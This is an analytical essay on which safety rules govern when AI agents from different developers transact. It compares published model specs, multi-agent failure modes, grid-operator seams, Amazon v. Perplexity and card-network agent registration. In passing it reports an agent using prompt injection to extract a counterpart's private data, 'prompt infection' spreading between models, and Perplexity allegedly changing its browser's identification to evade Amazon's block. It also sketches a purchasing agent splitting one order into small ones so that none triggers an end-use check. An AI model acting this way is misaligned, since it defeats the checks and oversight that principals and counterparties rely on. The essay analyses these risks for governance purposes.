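# Whose safety rules apply when AI agents from different developers act together

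## Two agents, two sets of rules, one action

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal set by a person or organisation. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and negotiate with suppliers. Each agent works within limits set by the company that trained its model and the organisation that deployed it. When agents from two organisations deal with each other, each works within its own set of limits, and usually nobody wrote either set with the other in mind.

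There are four broad answers to whose rules should govern what the agents do together. Each agent could follow its own company's rules. Whoever runs the site or network where the agents meet could set the rules. The organisations could agree on shared rules, or a coordinator with binding powers could decide for them. The operators of neighbouring electricity grids have argued over a similar problem for more than twenty years, and their record offers a way to test all four answers.

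### What limits an agent

A chatbot asked about an email will draft one, while an agent can find the information, write the email and send it (Bhatia, 2026, *I've been using an AI agent for a month*). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action, the result comes back as new input, and the model plans again. This lets the agent try another approach when the first one fails, including approaches that nobody foresaw.

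A model's developer is the company that trains it, and an agent's deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent's safety policy is the full set of rules that limit what it may do, arranged in four layers.

Developers build the bottom layer of rules into the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses the document in training. OpenAI's counterpart is its *Model Spec* (2025), which it updated in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI gives every policy and instruction a level of authority and tells the model to put the higher level first. Customers cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults are weaker, so a user who asks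 for a comic insult will generally get one despite a standing policy against abuse. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is only one component of its safety strategy.

The provider's usage terms come next, and they bind people. OpenAI describes them as its expectations of how people should use its products, in a passage reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*. The terms apply regardless of which requests the model would carry out.

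The deployer then adds permissions, such as a spending limit, a list of tools and a point at which a person must approve, and can enforce many of these in code. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, gives the example of a mailbox. The agent requests all emails, and a line of code that the agent cannot change narrows the request to one user's emails. Hylak worries that this protection stops working once agents talk to each other. His roommate's agent should be able to learn from his own agent whether he has bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers come from the same list of orders, so a permission to read the list cannot allow one and block the other.

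Last come the terms of the service where the agent acts, for instance a marketplace that bans price-fixing or rejects messages with missing fields.

All of this ranks obligations on one side of a deal. Anthropic names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its service, and the end users. (Operators are called deployers above; OpenAI, confusingly, calls them "developers".) The company on the other side of the deal is not a principal, and its rules have no place in the ranking.

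### An order for solvent

In an invented example, a manufacturer of industrial coatings runs a purchasing agent on a model from developer A, and a chemical distributor runs a sales agent on a model from developer B. The manufacturer needs 2,000 litres of a solvent for a customer's job, and its agent asks the distributor's agent for a quote. The solvent has many ordinary uses and a few dangerous ones, so B's rules require an end-use check, in which the sales agent must establish what the solvent is for and who will receive the product before it accepts an order. A's rules forbid the purchasing agent to disclose customer data. The sale is a joint action because it needs steps from two agents under different safety policies. Each agent is the other's counterparty agent.

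Once the sales agent asks who the coating is for, both agents can follow their rules only by declining to trade. If the sale is to go ahead, one of them has to break its rule. In practice, one side is likely to relax its rule slightly. The purchasing agent answers "industrial coating" and the sales agent accepts it, so B's check is completed without establishing who the coating is for.

A has good reasons for its privacy rule. The sender cannot recall customer data once another organisation has it, as Reid and colleagues point out. The purchasing agent also cannot be sure that the question is honest. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that in one of them an agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting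 text that the other model will treat as an instruction. A certificate might allow the sale to go ahead. An agent can use existing techniques to prove a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the account balance, and a trusted body could vouch for an end use in a similar way. But B would have to accept the certificate and A would have to permit it, so the two sides would still need an agreement.

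Now suppose the order form has a field labelled "authorised" and the purchasing agent enters "yes". The manufacturer means that a manager approved the spending. The distributor takes it to mean that the buyer has cleared the end use. The solvent ships and both companies' records show a completed check, but nobody has looked at what the solvent is for, because each side assumed the other had. Reid and colleagues use the same word to illustrate how a shared form can carry two meanings. They call the failure silent because each agent acts correctly on its own reading.

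They also describe a related failure in a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent read its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit with a seller who cannot see the correction. The buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

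The solvent sale can go wrong even when the rules are compatible and the words are clear. Suppose B's rules waive the end-use check for orders of up to 20 litres, because small amounts do little harm. The purchasing agent has instructions to get the goods quickly, and small parcels ship the same day, so it places 100 orders of 20 litres each. Every order complies with both safety policies, and 2,000 litres leave the warehouse without an end-use check. This manufacturer is harmless, but a buyer with worse intentions could split its orders the same way, and so could an agent acting without its principal's knowledge. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the work by Reid and colleagues, makes the general point that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

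These gaps need different fixes. When rules conflict, someone has to decide which one takes precedence. When each side assumes a check has been done, the two sides have to agree on what counts as a check and who does it. When individually harmless acts add up to harm, someone has to track the total. The distributor could do that by counting each customer's orders, but if the agent spreads its orders over five distributors, none of them can see the total.

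### How much the two sides share

Who can make such repairs depends on how much governance the two sides already share. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a scheme that sorts deployments into three tiers on this basis.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect, change or switch off any of them. If the manufacturer owned the distributor and ran both agents, it could settle the solvent dispute with an internal instruction.

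Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and no single organisation controls the whole. The participants may write the rules themselves, as in a standing supply contract, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. Either way, the arrangement combines an agreement that binds the organisations with shared technical systems (identity checks, message formats, logs) that the agents use. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

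Open environments have no common framework. An agent meets counterparties it cannot identify, so it should distrust them by default. Its deployer can restrict it to a narrow set of harmless actions, or adopt voluntary standards and have it deal only with agents that demonstrably meet the same ones. Reid and colleagues note that much of the infrastructure for the second option does not yet exist.

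The tier depends on the relationship between the organisations rather than the technology. The same two agents could place the same solvent order under a supply contract, where a clause might specify which rule takes precedence, or through the distributor's public website, where no such clause exists. Most of the hard cases are in the federated and open tiers.

### How often agents from different organisations meet

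In mid-2026, few AI agents were deliberately linked to one another. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". This was true even inside single firms, where organisations had several agents each but had not connected them. Between companies, even the advanced cases tended to have an agent on only one side. Agents from the company Pactum, for example, negotiated on behalf of Walmart with suppliers' human negotiators. The consultations covered a selection of firms, so the finding is an informed impression rather than a count. It does match Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published the same week, which describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy" but expects an imminent rise in real-world encounters between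 agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from July, reports that agents are already negotiating supplier contracts and processing purchases, while companies must work out how much authority to give them.

Instinct, a personal agent with its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, makes bookings and purchases for its users. Its maker raised $1 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion, four times its valuation a month earlier. 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese interview with the founder, puts Instinct's transactions at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. Users have begun to have their agents deal with each other. In a post that Hylak reproduces, a man reports that he told his Instinct to get a Netflix code from his sister's Instinct. Those two agents acted for different people under the same developer's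 rules, so the exchange shows only half of the problem. But ByteDance, Tencent and Manus have launched personal agents too, and an agent that can phone or email anyone can reach a rival developer's agent as easily as one from its own developer.

The experiments have the same limitation. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents swapped books for employees in six offices. When the researchers re-ran the trades with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. If that carries over to commerce, a deployer cannot fully make up for a weaker model by writing better instructions. But every agent was a Claude and one company ran the market, so the experiment belongs in the singular tier.

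In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to 凤凰网, that Anthropic was working on norms for agents that negotiate with other agents and had asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching a fair outcome. Open questions included how often an agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. The company had also explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

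Agents from different developers already work together in one field, software development. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex side by side on a shared codebase, under the project's licence and its maintainers' review. Reid and colleagues also note that consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer-service systems. Neither case required anyone to connect two agents on purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Virtual Agent Economies* that, on the current course, an economy of agents would emerge spontaneously and mix freely with the human one. Deals between two companies' agents with no person on either side remain poorly documented. Unplanned meetings are a better reason than such deals to settle the rules early, because they can happen before the companies have agreed on a contract.

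### Neighbours on the electricity grid

A grid operator runs a region's transmission network and usually its wholesale power market. In much of the United States, the grid operator is a regional transmission organization, which operates lines that several utilities own. PJM covers the area from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, MISO runs down the middle of the country, and SPP covers the Great Plains. Power stations offer electricity at a price, and the operator finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line. Reliability coordinators have the highest authority over the safe operation of their part of the grid, and an organisation can hold both roles, as SPP does.

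A utility can buy power from a distant station and pay for a route along named lines, but the current spreads over all the lines that connect the two places, with more of it taking the paths that impede it less. Some of it crosses networks whose operators have no part in the sale, which engineers call loop flow. This uses capacity on the neighbour's lines and can bring one of them to its limit. Operators therefore monitor certain lines or groups of lines, called flowgates, against a limit. FERC's *Seams Coordination in the Western Interconnection* (2025), a paper by staff of the US energy regulator, describes the traditional remedy in the eastern grid, in which coordinators used a shared calculator, introduced in 1998, to trace which transactions were loading a flowgate and then ordered cuts. The calculator did not factor in the cost of the cuts.

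A seam is the boundary between two grid operators whose rules, models or markets differ. Power lines cross it uninterrupted, but the differing rules cause problems. In the early 2000s, Bailey and Eaton's *An Update on North American Electricity Markets* defined seams issues as impediments to trade and delivery between regions that cause inefficiency or threaten reliability. Its comparison of the north-eastern markets shows how small the differences could be. New York bought its ten-minute spinning reserve, the spare capacity that can respond almost at once, by auction, while neighbouring PJM procured it outside an auction. New York and PJM included the cost of a congested line in local prices, while New England recovered it through a general charge. Each choice was defensible within its own market, but together they made it harder to sell power across the boundary.

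This history is useful for thinking about AI agents because neighbouring grid operators kept separate rules, were physically affected by each other's decisions, and argued their disputes before a regulator that published its orders. The best example is the seam, or boundary, between MISO and PJM. Around 2000, a group of utilities in Illinois, Ohio and Virginia asked to form their own regional organisation between the two. FERC refused in 2001, citing the seams this would create, and told the utilities to consider joining MISO or PJM. It later ordered MISO and PJM to build a common market, but in 2004 they produced a joint operating agreement instead, a contract under which they share data and coordinate operations while each keeps its own market. Other pairs of operators later signed similar agreements.

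No published work appears to have compared this record with the problem of AI agents, so each comparison has to be justified separately. Grid operators are few, know one another, and can meter the power that crosses a boundary. An agent on the open internet may have none of these advantages. Even within electricity, the lessons sometimes transfer poorly. FERC's staff warn that the eastern agreements cannot simply be copied in the western states, where utilities that join the new markets will keep control of their own lines and an agreement may need many more signatures.

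## The view that each developer's rules stay with its own agent

In the simplest of the four answers, each agent follows its own developer's rules and its own deployer's limits wherever it operates, and treats the other agent as an outsider. This requires no agreement between companies, and it is the default because two companies that have never dealt with each other have no shared rules to follow.

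### The case for it

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else. OpenAI, for example, tests its models against individual clauses of the *Model Spec*. Each test is a short conversation, which may include messages from software tools, and a grading model scores the reply against a rubric. In one test, the deployer has set up a "HaikuBot" that may answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The correct response is one haiku. The chemical distributor in the solvent example cannot test the manufacturer's agent this way and sees only the messages the agent sends.

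Such tests are limited because a short scripted conversation reveals little about how a model copes with an agent that changes its approach over several days of bargaining. OpenAI (2025) also acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. But a developer can retrain its model when it finds a fault, which a counterparty cannot do.

A developer's rules also come from a named company that outsiders can hold to what it has published, though who is liable when the rules fail is a separate question. In the Spec, OpenAI makes promises about its own conduct as well as the model's. One is that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to compromise objectivity on purpose.

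Keeping each developer's rules with its own agent also avoids the need for agreements between developers. If ten developers each wanted an agreement with every other, they would need 45 agreements, and a hundred deployers would need 4,950. On the open internet, a developer may have no one to make an agreement with, but it can still change the rules of its own model without anyone's consent.

The best argument for this view is that if outsiders can relax an agent's rules, those rules don't protect against the outsiders they exist to stop. Suppose the distributor's sales agent waived its end-use check for any buyer whose own policy was that such checks are unnecessary. A dishonest buyer could then avoid the check just by writing such a policy.

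Hylak doubts that surrounding code can limit agents that talk to each other, and expects the limits to move into the model itself. He argues that asking users to approve each exchange would not scale, because people who face endless requests end up turning the checks off. He thinks agents will have to learn the social conventions about who may know what, perhaps with help from classifiers (models that screen messages). If he is right, developers will have to do much of the work, since most deployers do not train the models they use.

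One of Hylak's own examples suggests the opposite. Meta's AI support assistant would send a password reset for any account to any email address the requester gave. Hylak supposes that the assistant's tool let the model fill in both the account and the address. If ordinary code had looked up the account, no message to the model could have changed it. A rule inside the model can handle a question about dish soap that code cannot, but a clever message can sometimes get the model to break the rule.

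### What the published rules say about other agents

OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI, the deployer and the user, in that order. Text the model encounters while working, such as a web page or a tool result, has no authority unless someone in the chain grants it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes the same order and the same default of ignoring instructions in untrusted data. It calls the chain of command a good but imperfect implementation, and its main general complaint is that the examples often assume the most convenient circumstances. Those circumstances would not include another developer's agent that asks a legitimate question but follows a conflicting rule.

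Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should treat instructions from anyone who is not its principal, including another AI agent, as information to weigh. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it. Agents cannot expand authority by passing it down a chain. If the agents around Claude drift towards something harmful, Claude should refuse to go along and alert a person where it can.

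Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft. The company opened it to six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026 and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the models must resist changes to the core rules from external content and stay within the bounds that operators request. They may not collude to evade human oversight. Any agent that a Microsoft model delegates work to must operate under at least the same safety limits and obey shutdown instructions.

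Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have hard rules that no customer can lift, and theirs forbid help with weapons capable of mass casualties. If the solvent buyer announced a plan to make a chemical weapon, an agent following any of these documents should refuse. The documents give less guidance on an order that looks ordinary. The table compares how they apply to the order form with the ambiguous "authorised" field. Its last column is an inference from the general rules.

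| Document | Whose instructions count | Text from outside | The sales agent reads "authorised: yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | OpenAI, then the deployer, then the user | No authority unless someone in the chain grants it | **Accepts**, if the distributor has told it to rely on that field |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, the deployer and the user, with more trust generally going to the earlier ones | Information to weigh; a relayed approval is a report of an approval | **Asks** who approved what, if the order looks consequential |
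| Microsoft's draft code | The code overrides user preferences; operators set the bounds of the task | Cannot change the core rules | **Accepts**, if the operator's bounds allow it |

The two documents differ only in emphasis, and the difference could disappear in practice. OpenAI also wants its models to be careful about real-world side effects, so a cautious model might ask the same question under either document.

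The rules differ more sharply if the distributor's agent hands the end-use check to a screening company's agent. Under Microsoft's draft, the screening agent would need limits at least as strict as those of the distributor's agent, which would somehow have to find out whether it had them. Under Anthropic's rule, a Claude agent could use a screening agent with looser rules, but could not treat the reply "cleared" as carrying more authority than the screening company had.

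An agent's authority also depends on how its message arrives. When the purchasing agent types into the sales chat on the distributor's website, it takes the place of a user. Anthropic's constitution states that a party's role in the conversation determines its standing, and that an AI agent can be a principal. The sales agent should then treat the purchasing agent's requests as a user's, within the limits the distributor has set. If the purchasing agent sends the same words by email and the sales agent opens the email with a tool, the words are only information. OpenAI's ranking leads to the same distinction. A counterparty's agent can therefore gain some authority by choosing a different channel, although its developer's rules still have no authority over the agent it is dealing with.

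An agent's rules may come from a different company than the one whose brand is on the service. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's draft binds the company's own models but not the other developers' models that it hosts. Two agents that a business runs through Microsoft could therefore be subject to different developers' rules.

### How separate rules combine

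If every agent keeps its own rules, what a group of them will do depends on how many have to agree. A sale needs both a buyer and a seller, so either one's agent can stop it by refusing, and the stricter agent's rules decide whether it goes ahead. But the buyer can usually choose among sellers. If one distributor's agent refuses, the purchasing agent can ask the next, so whether the buyer can find a seller depends on the distributor whose agent has the loosest rules.

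Real transactions often need approval from one particular agent and from any one of several others. If a purchasing agent can order from five distributors' agents, an order can go through when the buyer's rules and at least one distributor's rules allow it. A strict distributor's rules therefore don't block an order that a less strict distributor would accept.

Agents also apply their rules imperfectly. Suppose each of five agents refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five refuse is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 23%. Similarly, if a legitimate request needs approval from all five, and each approves such requests 95% of the time, the request has about a 77% chance of passing. An error rate that looks tolerable in one agent becomes a serious problem in a group, and the problem worsens as the number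 of agents grows.

| Number of agents | At least one accepts a harmful request | All approve a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |

A single developer can do little to lower the figures in the middle column. If one of the five agents refused every harmful request, the chance that at least one of the others would accept would still be 18.5%. To bring the chance for the whole group down to 5%, all five would have to refuse about 99% of the time. If one agent had no relevant rule and accepted everything, the chance would be 100% however often the other four refused. Strictness also puts a developer at a disadvantage, because its customers lose sales to the customers of a looser developer.

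Requiring every agent's consent gives much better protection. A harmful request that needs all five agents gets through only if all five make a mistake, which under the same assumptions happens once in 3.2 million attempts. However, nearly a quarter of legitimate requests fail. Strict rules can also block useful work between companies that disagree about what to allow. *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft forbids exploit code but distinguishes defensive security research from the ability to carry out attacks. If a bank's security agent needed working exploit code from a Microsoft agent to test a repair, the job would stop, even if the bank's own developer allowed it.

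Computer security has names for these two ways of combining rules. XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS for writing access rules, lets an administrator apply several policies to one request and choose how to combine the results. Under "deny overrides", one refusal blocks the request, while under "permit overrides", one approval is enough even if other policies refuse. A hospital might use "deny overrides" for releasing patient records and "permit overrides" for a medicine cabinet that any doctor on duty may open.

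The administrator chooses the method before any request arrives, but nobody makes that choice when the agents belong to different companies. Whether a refusal is final then depends on how many other sellers there are and whether the buyer's agent can reach them, not on how dangerous the request is. A common solvent with many suppliers is in effect governed by "permit overrides" and a rare one with a single supplier by "deny overrides", even if the common one is more dangerous.

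XACML also allows a policy to return "not applicable", so the system can tell a policy that approves a request from one that has no rule about it. Agents exchanging ordinary messages have no such convention, so the distributor could not tell that the manufacturer's "yes" did not address the end use.

### When the agents share a model

The 23% and one in 3.2 million figures hold only if mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when a few developers supply the models for many companies. Five distributors may have different brands and instructions but use the same model.

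In the extreme case, all five agents respond identically to every request, so asking five is the same as asking one. Sharing a model then lowers the chance that at least one agent accepts a harmful request from 23% to 5%, and raises the chance that a legitimate request passes all five from 77% to 95%. But it also raises the chance that all five accept a harmful request from one in 3.2 million to one in 20, which removes the protection from requiring everyone's consent. Much less overlap still removes most of that protection. If the agents respond identically in one case out of ten and independently in the rest, all five accept a harmful request about once in 200 attempts.

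The improvement against a buyer who shops around is also fragile, because the 5% is an average over many requests and an attacker can choose which ones to send. A wording that works on one distributor will probably work on every other distributor that uses the same model. Different instructions from each deployer might make the distributors' failures more independent, though perhaps not by much. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, but that result was about bargaining and may not hold for refusals.

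*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) warns that a supervising model built in the same way as the agents it monitors can inherit their biases, and that several such supervisors can fail together. It recommends using varied sources of oversight and separating the supervisors' authority. It also describes "prompt infection", in which one model accepts an instruction hidden in another's output and passes it on. This can lead agents from different developers to make related mistakes, so buying models from several companies is only a partial defence. This conceptual paper reports no experiments of its own, but its point about shared weaknesses does not depend on its wider theory.

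### What no single agent's rules can cover

The main objection is that nobody's rules apply to the joint action as a whole. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach". Bisconti and colleagues trace the problem to developers' safety methods. Training, prompts and output filters are designed for one model answering one user under stable supervision, and they govern each reply separately. When one model's output becomes another's input, the result can be harmful even if every reply complied with the rules.

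Data leakage is one of their examples. Each model can enforce its own access limits while the combined outputs reveal the protected information. In the solvent sale, the purchasing agent is not allowed to name its customer. It gives the distributor's agent the coating's technical specification and gives a haulier's agent the delivery postcode. Neither fact alone identifies the customer, but the two together might, and the distributor and the haulier do business with each other every week. Developer A could forbid its agent from disclosing either fact, but then the agent could not arrange a delivery.

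Defenders of separate rules can reply that a strict agent can still decline. This gives it an advantage over grid operators, who cannot refuse the loop flow from a neighbour's sale. The distributor's agent can refuse the order, and developer A's rules cannot force it to ship. Refusal matters most when the agent controls something the buyer cannot get elsewhere. It matters less when there are four other distributors, or when the work is half done and stopping would itself cause damage.

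An agent also needs a reason to decline. The sales agent could refuse any of the 100 orders of 20 litres, but each is within its rules and looks like a normal small purchase. If a developer told its agents to refuse any order that might be part of something larger, they would turn away most of their legitimate customers, because almost any order might be. The buyer with the 100 orders could then go to a distributor whose agent had no such rule.

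## The view that the site or network where the agents meet sets the rules

Agents from different companies often meet on a system that another company runs, such as a marketplace, a retailer's website or a payment network. On the second view, that company, the host, sets the rules for everything the agents do there, whatever rules their developers have written. Many hosts already claim this power, but an American appeals court has since taken away one legal means of enforcing it.

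### The case for the host

A host can see more than either agent. If the five distributors in the solvent example all sold through one marketplace, the marketplace could add up the small orders that none of them could total alone. It could also define the "authorised" field on its order form, so that the buyer's and seller's agents gave the word the same meaning.

The host has to deal with the damage too. When an agent orders the wrong goods or exposes an account, customers complain to the shop and its staff handle the returns. Amazon (2025) argued in a letter to the AI company Perplexity that a site has to know which visitors are agents so it can monitor them and restrict conduct that erodes customers' trust or endangers their private data.

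A host can also block offenders from all the sellers on its site at once. If the marketplace checked requests before they reached any seller, and did so as reliably as one distributor's agent, the chance that at least one of five sellers accepts a harmful request would fall from 23% to about 1%. This assumes that the marketplace's mistakes are independent of the sellers' and that the buyer cannot try again.

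House rules are also familiar and easy to set up. A hundred deployers can each accept one set of terms instead of negotiating with one another. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said such services should respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

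Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on sites such as Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. But Comet did not show websites when the Assistant was in use. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and a string that named the Assistant would have let Amazon block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it.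 The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts but Amazon had refused it access, so the case seemed to depend on whose permission counted. A precedent favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company.

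The district court agreed with Amazon in March 2026. It found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On appeal, the companies disputed whether the user or Perplexity was visiting Amazon's store. Perplexity said that none of its computers had ever contacted Amazon's. It likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and said the software had no intent apart from the user's. Amazon replied that the Assistant acted autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant behaved like an efficient human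 shopper.

A three-judge panel sided with Perplexity on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the panel reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the person accessing Amazon's computers is the user, because the Assistant is a tool. On these facts, receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

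Because the panel found that the user was the visitor, it did not need to ask whether Perplexity had authorisation, and it never decided whether a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. It also limited the ruling to the facts before it, leaving open other kinds of claim and cases where a developer has more control over its agent. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

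Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the decision as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs instead on Meta's cloud computers, where Meta also stores the account credentials that users provide, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A court might therefore find that Meta enters Amazon's servers in a way that Perplexity does not.

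Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law, and the case is again before the district court. Contract law gives the host less direct control over a developer than hacking law would have, because it was customers who accepted the conditions.

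### What hosts allow

Amazon's position is common but not universal. 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report on America's Black Friday sales, says that when the firm Human Forward tested 200 websites, about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase. eBay, United Airlines and the department store Kohl's restrict what agents can do. Walmart welcomes them, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). The e-commerce company Shopify welcomed Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it, as Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*.

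Hosts that admit agents still have to decide who pays for mistakes. In its terms, Best Buy disclaims responsibility for errors by digital agents. American Express plans to protect customers against mistaken charges when a qualifying registered agent makes the purchase. JPMorgan forbids outside agents from acting on customers' behalf. Chinese platforms more often supply the assistant themselves or connect to outside agents through a messaging standard, and their own systems handle the goods, delivery and after-sales service.

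These terms mostly determine who may enter and who bears the loss. They give an agent little guidance on which purchases to refuse.

Hosts are setting the terms while agents' share of e-commerce is still tiny. 凤凰网 reports that agents accounted for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier.

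### How a payment network admits an agent

Card networks are building systems that admit agents only if they meet certain conditions. Mastercard announced its system, Agent Pay, in April 2025, and Visa has a similar one. Suppose a driver wants her agent to buy wiper blades for no more than $40.

The company behind the agent first registers it with Mastercard, which verifies the agent before it can make payments. The driver then links her card to the agent and proves that she is the cardholder. She can prove this with a passkey, a secret key on her phone that signs a request once she unlocks it with her fingerprint or face. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on standards for agents that act and pay for people.

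Mastercard replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for that agent and within the limits the driver has approved. A thief who copied the token could not use it elsewhere.

At checkout, the shop has to distinguish a registered agent from an anonymous bot. In Visa's version, the agent signs its web requests with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a matching public key. The agent then pays with the token. The network passes the request to the driver's bank, which can see that an agent is paying and can still decline. If she later disputes the charge, there is a record of what she approved.

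American Express is moving in the same direction. In November it warned customers that agents which sign in with their passwords may no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot. The bank cannot tell an agent using a customer's password from the customer, so it cannot limit one without limiting the other. If agents are registered, the network can also withdraw a misbehaving agent's access at every shop at once.

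Such a scheme can establish which agent is paying, who authorised it and up to what amount, but not whether the purchase is a good idea or matches what the customer asked for. 凤凰网 reports that Visa gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 models from 12 laboratories, and that 42.8% of the runs failed. In 54% of the failures, or about 23% of all runs, the model still decided to buy something. Some of the chosen goods did not match the request. The test involved no real payments, but a valid token and a spending limit would not have blocked the wrong product at an acceptable price.

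The same gap exists for dangerous goods. A manager at the coatings manufacturer can approve $8,000 for solvent, and the network can correctly confirm the approval without anyone asking what the solvent is for. A card network usually receives information about the seller and the amount but not the product, so it has little basis for asking.

### Hosts with something to sell

A host that sets safety rules may also gain from keeping agents out. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue by TechSpot's account, and an agent that goes straight to a product bypasses sponsored listings. Amazon also offers its own shopping tools. Rufus recommends items and manages carts, and Buy For Me lets users shop across brands within Amazon's app (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about serving ads than making shopping easier.

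It is hard to tell from a rule alone whether the host wants safety or a commercial advantage. Requiring agents to identify themselves is a reasonable safety measure, since a host cannot monitor agents it cannot recognise, but it also lets the host shut out a competitor's agents. As long as developers expect agents that identify themselves to be turned away for commercial reasons, they have a reason to hide their agents' identity, and if they do, the host loses the information it needs for safety. A host could remove that reason by promising to admit any agent that identifies itself and meets published conditions, though developers would have to trust it to apply those conditions fairly.

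The evidence in the Perplexity case suggests some caution about hosts' safety claims. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith found this harm more abstract than those in earlier cases and noted that customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon's security evidence was also limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

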